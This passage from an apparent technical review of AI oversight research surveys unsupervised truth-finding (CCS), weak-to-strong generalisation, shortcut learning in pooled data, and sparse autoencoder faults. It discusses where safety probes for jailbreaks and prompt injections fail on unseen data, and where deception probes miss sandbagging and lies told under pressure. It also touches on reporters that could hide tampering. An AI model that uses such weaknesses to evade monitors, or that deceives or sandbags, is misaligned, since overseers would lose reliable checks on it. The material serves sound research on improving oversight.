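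These counterexamples show that a remedy can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, because they want methods that still work on systems far more capable than people. By that standard they had no solution, although Christiano gave a 50% chance that one exists. They considered the penalty on computation time more promising than the data remedies, since a well-chosen dataset might make simulating a person too slow. For present use, they recommend training several reporters with different data and penalties and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering.

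### Searching for truth without labels

If labels carry people's mistakes, one response is to train without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and records the language model's activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that a probe can't simply detect which word was used. A linear probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

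[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out answering 0.5 to everything, which would add 0.25 to the loss for each question.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels gave 83.7%. CCS often worked with very few questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues argued that truth has a logical consistency that few other features in a language model are likely to share.

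Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth in this way. Any yes-or-no property h of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters, can be written as 1 or 0. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero and the loss is at its minimum.

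A second theorem covers probes with imperfect loss. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their old values on any set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions but leaves the first term of the loss unchanged. The second term is also unchanged once the researchers correct it to reward confidence near 1 as well as near 0. Any CCS probe therefore has a counterpart with the same loss for any possible set of answers. The theorems do not guarantee that a linear probe can express such a counterpart or that training would find it.

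The experiments show that training does find some unwanted features. Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews to test CCS probes on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both statements about each review. Many probes then separated the two words perfectly, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the text instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the probes might have been detecting only whether her word matched the proposed answer. In a subtler test, the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the probes then gave her wrong answer for new company texts. Flan-T5-XXL, a model trained to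 follow instructions, was more resistant, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes followed it.

CCS is also sensitive to its random starting weights, which is a separate fault. Burns, Ye and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of their starts, so their results include probes that the original procedure might have discarded. Restarts help when some runs get stuck at a high loss. They don't help when two features have equally low loss, and they make things worse if the unwanted feature has the slightly lower loss. The failures didn't depend on unlucky starts, because principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and needs no random starting weights, also separated "Banana" from "Shed".

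More reviews with the same random words would not have helped either, because both features would still satisfy the loss. A probe trained on true labels worked well in all these experiments, but an auditor who needs true labels must again rely on the fallible reviewer to provide them.

### Strong models trained on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when the reviewer is less capable than the model learning from it. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They then measured how far the larger model's accuracy had risen from the small model's toward that of a large model trained on true labels. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one could reach 90% with true labels, a larger model that reaches 75% with the small model's labels has closed half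 the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and are now several generations old. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Reward models for ChatGPT answers usually recovered only about 10%.

With unlimited data, a student trained to match the weak labels should imitate them perfectly and recover none of the gap. The training curves moved in that direction. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before it had seen every example once. Since it had not yet seen any example twice, it was learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes rather than memorising individual examples. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two common cures for overfitting, made no significant difference.

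Stopping training when true accuracy was highest recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap for reward models and about 15 points more on language tasks. This requires true labels, so the researchers call it cheating. On the language tasks, stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest recovered about 10 points less than stopping by true accuracy. An auditor whose validation labels share the reviewer's blind spot would have the same difficulty finding the best point to stop.

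A student goes wrong faster when the mistakes are easier to learn. One experiment compared several sets of labels with the same number of errors. Students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than a weak model's natural errors, and they often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. In an extreme test, each prompt included the weak model's answer, which made copying it trivial. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks.

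Changing the training objective helped more than early stopping. The researchers replaced part of each weak label with the student's own current answer, so a confident student was penalized less for disagreeing with its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change was less useful, and sometimes harmful, when the two models were close in size. It also depends on the student's own answers being better than the labels, and it recovered under 5% of the gap when the supervisor's labels were trivial to copy.

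### Whether the truth is easier to learn

The success of these students supports a reply to the pessimistic argument. A pretrained model already represents a great deal about what is true, so labels may only need to indicate which of its existing concepts to use. Reporting the truth may then be easier to learn than reproducing a reviewer's particular mistakes. Christiano and colleagues also thought it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural solution.

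The OpenAI study offers some evidence for this. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Training on weak labels also made the truth easier to read from the student's activations, even though the student's answers had picked up some of the supervisor's mistakes. A linear probe fitted with true labels scored 72% on the original model and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels.

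The main objection is that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's. Language models learn from human text, and predicting that text requires some grasp of what people believe, including their errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn that human supervision may work less well than their results suggest. The post *New paper shows truthfulness & instruction-following don't generalize by default* introduces 15 difficult generalisation tests. It argues that many concepts correlate with truthfulness and that training can't be expected to pick the intended one.

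Both sides can be right at different stages of training. If the truth is easier to learn, it has a head start like the 100 units in the code-review example. That would explain why the students' accuracy rose before it fell. Enough data will outweigh any fixed head start when the labels contain systematic mistakes. But if the labels are perfect and both solutions fit them equally well, the data doesn't counteract the head start, which could then decide the outcome at any sample size.

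Later work mostly looks for better ways to use weak labels instead of collecting more of them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error, traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and advises against training on weak labels for too long. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses identifying whether the strong model already knows an answer, and *DC-W2S* (2026) trains on selected subsets of noisy labels for biological reasoning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) found that students often did worse than their supervisors when the data shifted. Its method, which learns how much weight to give each of several weak models, beat the alternatives by over 30% on shifted data and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. Labels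 from a new source can also help if their mistakes are different, though the new source can bring its own shortcuts.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the optimistic reply under harder conditions, with methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of answering hard ones. The full paper, *Three Challenges and Two Hopes for Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes three difficulties: features more prominent than truth, such as political leaning; training sets where nearly all examples are correct; and questions beyond the model's ability, which may still get confident answers. Combining several predictors or mixing the two kinds of method sometimes helped, but no technique did reliably well on all three.

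## How can added data strengthen a shortcut in a classifier or probe?

Combining examples from two sources can create a shortcut that neither source contains on its own, because an example's source may then predict its label. This can happen when an auditor adds a second source to cover cases that the first set of labels misses.

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest scans, 10% of which show a disease. All the scans come from there, so a classifier can't use the hospital to predict which patients are ill. Hospital B then adds 1,000 scans, 90% of which show the disease.

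| Scans (invented) | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 | 900 |
| Hospital B | 900 | 100 |

A rule that labels every scan from B diseased and every scan from A healthy is now right 90% of the time. It is wrong about all the diseased patients at A and all the healthy patients at B. A classifier can use this rule if the images contain any trace of where they were taken, such as the contrast of a particular scanner.

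Even a classifier with the lowest possible loss would use which hospital a scan came from. The image would have to favour disease by more than 9 to 1 for it to call a scan from A diseased, and favour health by the same margin for it to call a scan from B healthy. If the auditor wants a tool that judges the patient's lungs alone, minimising loss on the pooled data is the wrong objective.

### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

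Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays, each containing 100,000 to 243,000 images. They trained image classifiers on one collection and then on that collection plus another, making 108 comparisons across nine labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding". They tested every classifier on images from both hospitals and recorded its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy among four groups: the ill and healthy patients at each hospital.

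Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. When the researchers cut the pooled data to the size of the original collection, the share rose to 51%, so the extra images had offset some of the harm. They plot the size of each loss but give no average. Median worst-group accuracy was low, at 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia. The choice of metric also matters, since earlier work they cite found that pooling data from two hospitals improved average accuracy.

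The added images came from a hospital that was also in the test, which made the training data more like the test data but also linked the hospital to the disease. Fluid in the lungs, for example, appeared in 26% of images in one collection and 1.2% in another. The source was also easy to recognise. A network trained to identify it picked the right one of the four collections 73% of the time from the central 8 × 8 pixels alone, compared with 25% for guessing.

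In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whose hospital predicted the right label and fell for the others, which is good evidence that the classifiers used the hospital to predict the label. Compton and colleagues also note that in 44 of the 47 cases, the group with the lowest accuracy was one for which the hospital predicted the wrong label. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital's data helped.

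A common remedy is to balance the data so that the disease is equally frequent at each hospital. In the invented example, the auditor could keep only 11 of the 900 healthy scans from A, so that about 90% of the scans from each hospital show the disease. This removes the link between hospital and disease but discards 889 scans.

Compton and colleagues balanced their data in this way. Balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but only 33 of those 45 balanced pools did better than data from a single hospital. In the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discarded images. Balancing can also fail because it makes the hospital and the disease independent only overall. They may still be related among similar-looking images if an image only partly reveals its source.

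An auditor who can choose what to collect would do better to add another 800 scans of ill patients from A and 800 of healthy patients from B, which would break the link without discarding any scans.

### Choosing which source to add

Compton and colleagues tested each classifier on both hospitals. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, ask which other hospitals' data will improve a classifier for one hospital. They predicted patient deaths from intensive-care records at 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each. Adding one hospital's records to a logistic regression's training data raised AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

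Adding records reduces the effect of chance but may move the training data further from the patients the auditor cares about. Shen and colleagues propose adding the most similar sources first. To measure similarity, they train a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from the target hospital's, and average the probability the classifier gives that each of the candidate's records came from the candidate hospital. The average is near 0.5 when the two hospitals' records look alike and near 1 when they are easy to tell apart.

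For one target hospital, training on its own records gave an AUROC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of all the others, with the same number of records, left it at 0.842.

The rule is only a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, the similarity score correlated at −0.30 with the change in AUROC from training at one hospital and testing at another, so it explained about 9% of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not correlate significantly with that change. The rule ranks the candidates but gives no cut-off for when to stop adding them. For one neural network, adding even the three least similar hospitals helped slightly at one target.

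AUROC can also rise overall while accuracy falls for some patients. At the hospital where AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.855, accuracy for the worst-served demographic group fell from 75% to 50%, although Shen and colleagues think the small size of the groups explains this drop.

The similarity score can also help an auditor check whether a simple probe could use the source as a shortcut. If a simple classifier can't tell two sources apart, a probe of the same kind can't use the source to predict the label. If the classifier can, the auditor should check whether the label is more common in one source.

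### Why training settles on the shortcut

A classifier does not always learn a shortcut that is present in its data. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended feature. They trained a network on pairs of pictures, one above the other, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The intended feature was the lower picture, which showed a coat or a dress.

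When the upper picture was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than the clothes, the network was still 99% accurate after the researchers blanked out that picture. When the upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to classify, blanking it out reduced accuracy to 51%, about the same as guessing. Both networks had scored above 99% on ordinary validation images. The X-ray results fit this pattern, since adding a hospital almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often hurt detection of pneumonia, which is harder to detect.

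Easy features are usually learned first, and they can then slow the learning of harder ones. Let m be the margin, the log-odds that a classifier gives to the correct label. The logistic loss on one example is

ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and the size of its slope is 1/(1 + eᵐ). This slope multiplies every change that the example makes to the weights, including the weight on a feature the classifier has not learned yet. At m = 0, where the classifier is undecided, the slope is 0.5. If a shortcut raises the margin to 4, the slope falls to 0.018. The example then pushes the classifier towards the harder feature with about one twenty-eighth of its original force. Pezeshki and colleagues call this gradient starvation.

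In the invented example, suppose training has fitted the hospital first and gives each hospital's usual label a probability of 90%. The 1,800 scans that follow the pattern now have a slope of 0.1, and the 200 exceptions have a slope of 0.9. If the real sign of disease is equally clear in every scan, the total push towards it is

1,800 × 0.1 + 200 × 0.9 = 360

compared with 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 at the start. Learning is slower but has not stopped. If the hospital had predicted 99% of the labels, the push would have fallen to about 40.

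Half of the remaining training signal comes from the exceptions, the scans for which the hospital predicts the wrong label, and a large network may memorise them. Adding more scans in the same proportions leaves the hospital just as reliable a predictor. Adding scans from a third hospital where nearly everyone is ill would make it more reliable and so strengthen the shortcut. Later fine-tuning may not remove the shortcut if the new examples don't contradict it.

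### Probes for harmful prompts

Datasets for safety probes often resemble an extreme version of the two-hospital example. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests. As is usual, they took all the harmful prompts from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so a prompt's source dataset perfectly predicted its label. Across seven language models, the probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unseen harmful sets. These figures use a fixed threshold, so some of the loss may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a useless probe.

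Further tests suggest that the probes relied on wording. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these altered prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the altered prompts from two of the datasets, the probes classified 83–100% of them as harmless.

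The language models classified at least 96% of the original prompts correctly when asked directly. They could therefore recognise harm, but the probes had not learned to use that ability.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 105,000 prompts pooled from 18 datasets. The datasets included ordinary requests, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in material the model will read). Six datasets contained only attacks, and five contained only harmless text.

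With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and test. When Fomin trained the probe on all but one dataset at a time and tested it on the one left out, the AUROC was 0.912. The drop was 8 to 16.5 percentage points across four models and varied widely between datasets, as these results for Llama show.

| Dataset | Accuracy when the probe trained on other examples from it | Accuracy when the probe never saw it |
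|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| SafeGuard (attempts to manipulate context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time, so the probe could have used the source as a shortcut. But Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. In a probe on sparse autoencoder features, removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, so those directions also carry some useful information about attacks. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

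Fomin also left related datasets out of training together to measure what they contribute. Including two other injection datasets in the training data lowered accuracy on LLMail, a dataset of injections in emails, by 9.9 points. But for two datasets of direct harmful requests, including one in the training data raised accuracy on the other from 45% to 71% on average. Overall, related datasets raised accuracy by 2.6 points. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new dataset will help just because it contains the same type of attack.

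### Probes for deception and truthfulness

A deception probe can fail in a new setting even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers in role-playing scenarios. They tested it on two settings about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on the insider trading settings and 0.61 on sandbagging. Probes trained on these settings scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

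The researchers then restricted the role-play probe to 8–15 principal components, the main directions along which its training activations vary. They used labels from each target setting to choose the components, but still fitted the probe only on role-play. Its score rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading task and from 0.61 to 0.83 on sandbagging, so the role-play examples could support a much better probe than ordinary training produced.

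Labels from the target setting would not normally be available, so Yoo and Skapars also had a language model choose the directions. It read the training examples at each end of a direction and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. This worked well for insider trading, where the score rose to 0.88, but barely helped on sandbagging, where it reached 0.66. They tested only one model and one training set.

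*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares ways of varying the training data for deception probes. The probes learn from pairs of examples that share a factual statement but differ in whether the model is first told to be honest or deceptive. The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Examples of a new kind of dishonesty might therefore improve such a probe much more than facts about new subjects, which would probably help little.

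With the standard instructions, the AUROC on one set of lies told under pressure was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697, but the team picked those instructions after seeing the scores. When they used separate validation examples to choose the best single probe, the average AUROC over ten test sets rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) compares quantity and variety more directly. A truthfulness probe trained on one question-answering dataset failed to generalise, so the researchers assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. About 800 examples from each dataset were enough, and the researchers saw no significant gain from using more.

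How much varied training data can help depends on whether a model represents truth the same way across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions, and argues that too little data is not the only cause. If so, a single linear probe may have to compromise between tasks however much data it receives. *Rift* (2026) reports the opposite for prompted lies, with a deception probe that transferred across model families, ways of asking for the lie, and languages. In the language test, the researchers padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones so the probe could not use length as a shortcut.

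*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It argues that some directions in a model track truth across many domains, while others work in only one. Post-training seems to separate lies told to please the user from other falsehoods, so a probe for such lies may need examples of them even if the auditor already has many other false statements.

### When the missing data are known

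Added data can help a great deal when the auditor knows what the training set lacks. Google, for example, mostly left long prompts out of the training data for its cyberattack probes. Kramár and colleagues tested an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. When trained on short prompts, it missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data cut that to 1.3%, while the false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts rose from 0% to 1.2%.

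Adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. An automated search found a different probe design that missed 4.8% of the long attacks after training only on short prompts. Its overall weighted error was 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the probe trained on long prompts. The original failure therefore came partly from the probe's design, and the team could fix most of it without the extra data.

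## Why do feature dictionaries stop improving or learn the wrong features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn the wrong dictionary even though it trains on activations alone and so can't learn a reviewer's mistakes or a shortcut to a label. Its loss is lowest when a few dictionary entries reconstruct each activation, and the entries that do this best are often not the features that the language model uses.

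For an activation x, a standard SAE computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, and z lists the strength of every entry. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets its weight. Every entry is fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making entries longer and their strengths lower. Two newer designs, TopK and BatchTopK, drop the penalty and instead limit how many entries can be active. Researchers call the average number of active entries L0.

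### Absorption

Suppose a language model has a general feature for words that start with S and a specific feature for the word "short". Let their directions be f₁ and f₂, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The specific feature never appears without the general one, so the activation on the token "short" is f₁ + f₂.

The auditor wants one entry for each feature. A dictionary built that way rebuilds "short" from two entries at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. Another dictionary keeps the "starts with S" entry, f₁, for all the other S words but replaces the second entry with a merged one, (f₁ + f₂)/√2. The merged entry rebuilds "short" by itself at strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41, and the "starts with S" entry stays inactive on that word. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so the one with the merged entry has the lower loss at any positive λ. The objective is misspecified, and more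 data can't help because each further "short" adds 0.59λ to the gap between the two dictionaries' total losses.

Nothing keeps training at the intended dictionary either. If the second entry takes in only a fraction δ of the general feature, the penalty on "short" is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Every small step towards merging lowers the loss.

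Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved a version of the result in which the merged entry can be longer than 1, so that the penalty falls from 2 to 1. They also trained an SAE with four entries on 100 million synthetic activations built from four features. One feature appeared in 25% of activations and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features appeared only alongside the common one, the SAE merged them, while the other two entries stayed correct. A shortage of data can't explain the merging, because the SAE was trained on 100 million examples of only four features.

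The "short" example comes from a real SAE that Google DeepMind released for its open model Gemma-2-2B. The main "starts with S" entry is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where an entry for that word is active instead. The "short" entry points only about a fifth as much towards the "starts with S" direction as the main entry, but it is active at about five times the strength. Deleting the "short" entry had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the entry's "starts with S" component, deleting the entry had no significant effect.

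An auditor who looked only at tokens where the main entry is active would conclude that it detects words starting with S and would miss the exceptions. An entry for deception could have similar gaps. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and think their measure underestimates it. In their synthetic tests, a weaker form of absorption appeared even when the rare feature sometimes occurred alone.

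Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. *SAEBench* also found that absorption got worse with dictionary size in every design it tested, though only slightly in one. As the derivation predicts, Ghosh and colleagues found no steady reduction in absorption as training data increased from 5 million to 500 million activations, and SAEs trained on less data often did better than the reference run.

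### Dictionaries that are too small

A narrower dictionary has less absorption but more hedging, another fault, named in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). Hedging occurs when the dictionary has no room for a feature that is correlated with one it contains. Reconstruction error causes hedging, so changing the sparsity penalty often doesn't fix it.

Suppose an SAE has a single entry, and 30% of activations are f₁, 10% are f₁ + f₂, and the rest are zero. An entry equal to f₁ misses f₂ in the 10%, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the entry about 17 degrees towards f₂ adds a small error on the 30% but reduces the error on the 10% by more, so the average falls to 0.07. The loss is therefore lowest when the entry mixes the two features. If two features occur together less often than chance, the entry for one includes a negative amount of the other.

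To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 entries to a trained dictionary, then trained both the enlarged and the original version on another 250 million tokens. If the old entries had contained parts of features that now had their own entries, they should lose those parts. The researchers measured how far the old entries moved along the directions of the new entries, minus how far they moved along random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 entries or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case they added a single entry, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old entry that changed most represented the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

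Real models probably have more features than any practical dictionary has entries, and many of those features are correlated, so an auditor can't avoid both faults by choosing the right dictionary size.

### Starting from the true features

The same mixing occurs in a dictionary with enough entries if too few can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this with five synthetic features, one of which was correlated with the other four. Each feature was present in 40% of activations, so two were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly.

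They then set L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE at the true features. Training moved it away from them, and the four entries for the other features each took on some of the correlated one. When they made the correlation negative, the four entries took on a negative amount instead. A bad starting point can't explain this result, because the SAE began at the intended solution. (The same idea gives a general test for a wrong objective.)

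A small calculation shows why training leaves. Suppose features i and j are both present at strength 1, but only the entry for i can be active. The squared error is 1, because feature j is missing. Tilting entry i towards j by a small amount ε changes the error to

(1 − ε)² / (1 + ε²)

which is about 0.80 for ε = 0.1. On activations that contain i without j, the same tilt adds an error of only about 0.01. For small enough ε, the gain always outweighs the cost, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for any number of features in a simplified SAE without bias terms. Their proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, but in their experiments uncorrelated features didn't mix. The bias terms in the trained SAEs may account for the difference, since a bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature.

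In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, they set L0 to 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. This result could also help explain why the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested reconstructed activations fairly well but recovered so few of the true features.

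Correcting L0 partway through training may not be enough. An SAE that started with an L0 of 2, raised to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, still had many wrong entries after 5,000 more steps at 11. An SAE that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features. Both runs ended with the same objective, so the first SAE seems to have been stuck in a local minimum. The researchers didn't report whether much longer training would have fixed it.

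Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the dictionary's entries are, since entries that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions. On synthetic data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small probes on SAE entries also worked best around that L0. Most public SAEs they examined had an L0 below 100.

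The measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best one, because its curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. It also requires training SAEs at many L0 settings. There may be no single correct L0, since at 750 some entries appeared to become cleaner while others became more mixed. *SAEBench* recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across its tests, which is lower than the values these results suggest.

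### What longer training improves

Most of the benefit of SAE training comes early. *SAEBench* tested two SAE designs at six points in training, up to 500 million tokens. Many scores were close to their final values by 50 million tokens, and improvement was slow after that. According to the paper, though, small gains in a score can reflect large differences in quality, especially in bigger dictionaries.

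Agreement between separately trained dictionaries improves for longer. Ghosh and colleagues paired each entry of an SAE trained on less data with an entry of the 500-million reference, once by the directions that read from the activation and once by the directions that rebuild it. The table shows how often both methods gave the same pair, and how often the paired entries were also closely aligned (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the reading and rebuilding directions).

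| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: closely aligned | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: closely aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Sharing a partner is weak evidence that two entries mean the same thing. In one poorly aligned pair, the smaller run's entry was for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner in the reference was for mathematical formatting. Before basing a claim on one entry, an auditor should check that it reappears in another run.

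An entry can reappear across training runs and still be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on different amounts of data converge to the same features if, among other conditions, all the best solutions to the objective contain the same features. Those features may differ from the model's own. If the best solution merges "starts with S" into "short", two well-trained SAEs could learn identical merged entries.

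A dictionary's quality also depends on which activations it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as far apart as possible. In 79% of comparisons, a language model could more accurately describe the entries of dictionaries trained on the spread-out samples, as measured by whether its descriptions predicted where the entries were active. But these dictionaries were worse at reconstruction, probably because the spread-out samples contained too many unusually large activations. In a spread-out sample of 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, the average activation length was 29% above normal.

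### Repairs and what they cost

The best-known fix for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its entries in nested groups. The first group must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two groups together, and so on, and the loss adds up the errors at every level. If the "starts with S" entry is in the first group and the "short" entry is in a later one, leaving the general entry inactive on "short" increases the first group's error.

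In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures at typical sparsity levels. They reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK, and they often lost their advantage at an L0 above 200. On one of those five measures, they also had no advantage in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model.

Matryoshka SAEs also bring back hedging, because each inner group acts as a very small dictionary. The *Feature Hedging* paper proposes giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. Absorption removes some of the specific feature from the general entry and hedging adds some, so at the right weight the two errors can cancel. In a synthetic test with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inward improved several scores over both standard and ordinary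 Matryoshka SAEs. One of those scores came from deleting selected entries, a kind of test that Chanin later found unreliable. A single weight can't balance every pair of features, and the auditor has to train several SAEs to find a good weight.

Other repairs target dead entries, which more data of the same kind won't revive. SAE developers often address them by adding a term to the loss. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead keeps the product of each entry's encoder and decoder vectors at 1. The paper reports almost no dead entries, better reconstruction and more agreement between random seeds, without an extra loss term or any new settings to tune.

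This constraint does not rule out absorption. In the "short" example, the merged dictionary can pair the encoder vectors f₁ − f₂ and √2·f₂ with the decoder vectors f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, respectively. The dot product of each pair is exactly 1, so the merged dictionary satisfies the constraint and still has a lower L1 penalty.

### Dictionaries trained to predict text

Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce built the Predictive Concept Decoder, which learns its dictionary of concepts by predicting text instead of rebuilding activations. They hope that learning to predict a model's behaviour will teach the decoder what the model represents.

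The system inspects Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its encoder takes an activation from a middle layer, scores it against 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 highest scores. It turns these back into a vector for the decoder, a copy of Llama with a small set of trainable weights. Each training example is a passage of web text cut into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The decoder never receives the original activations. Later, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about Llama.

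The researchers trained the system on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens and measured the interpretability and coverage of its concepts. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each of 400 randomly chosen concepts, and a second model tried to predict from the description where the concept would be active. To measure coverage, they took user attributes such as marital status and checked how well the best single concept could identify each one.

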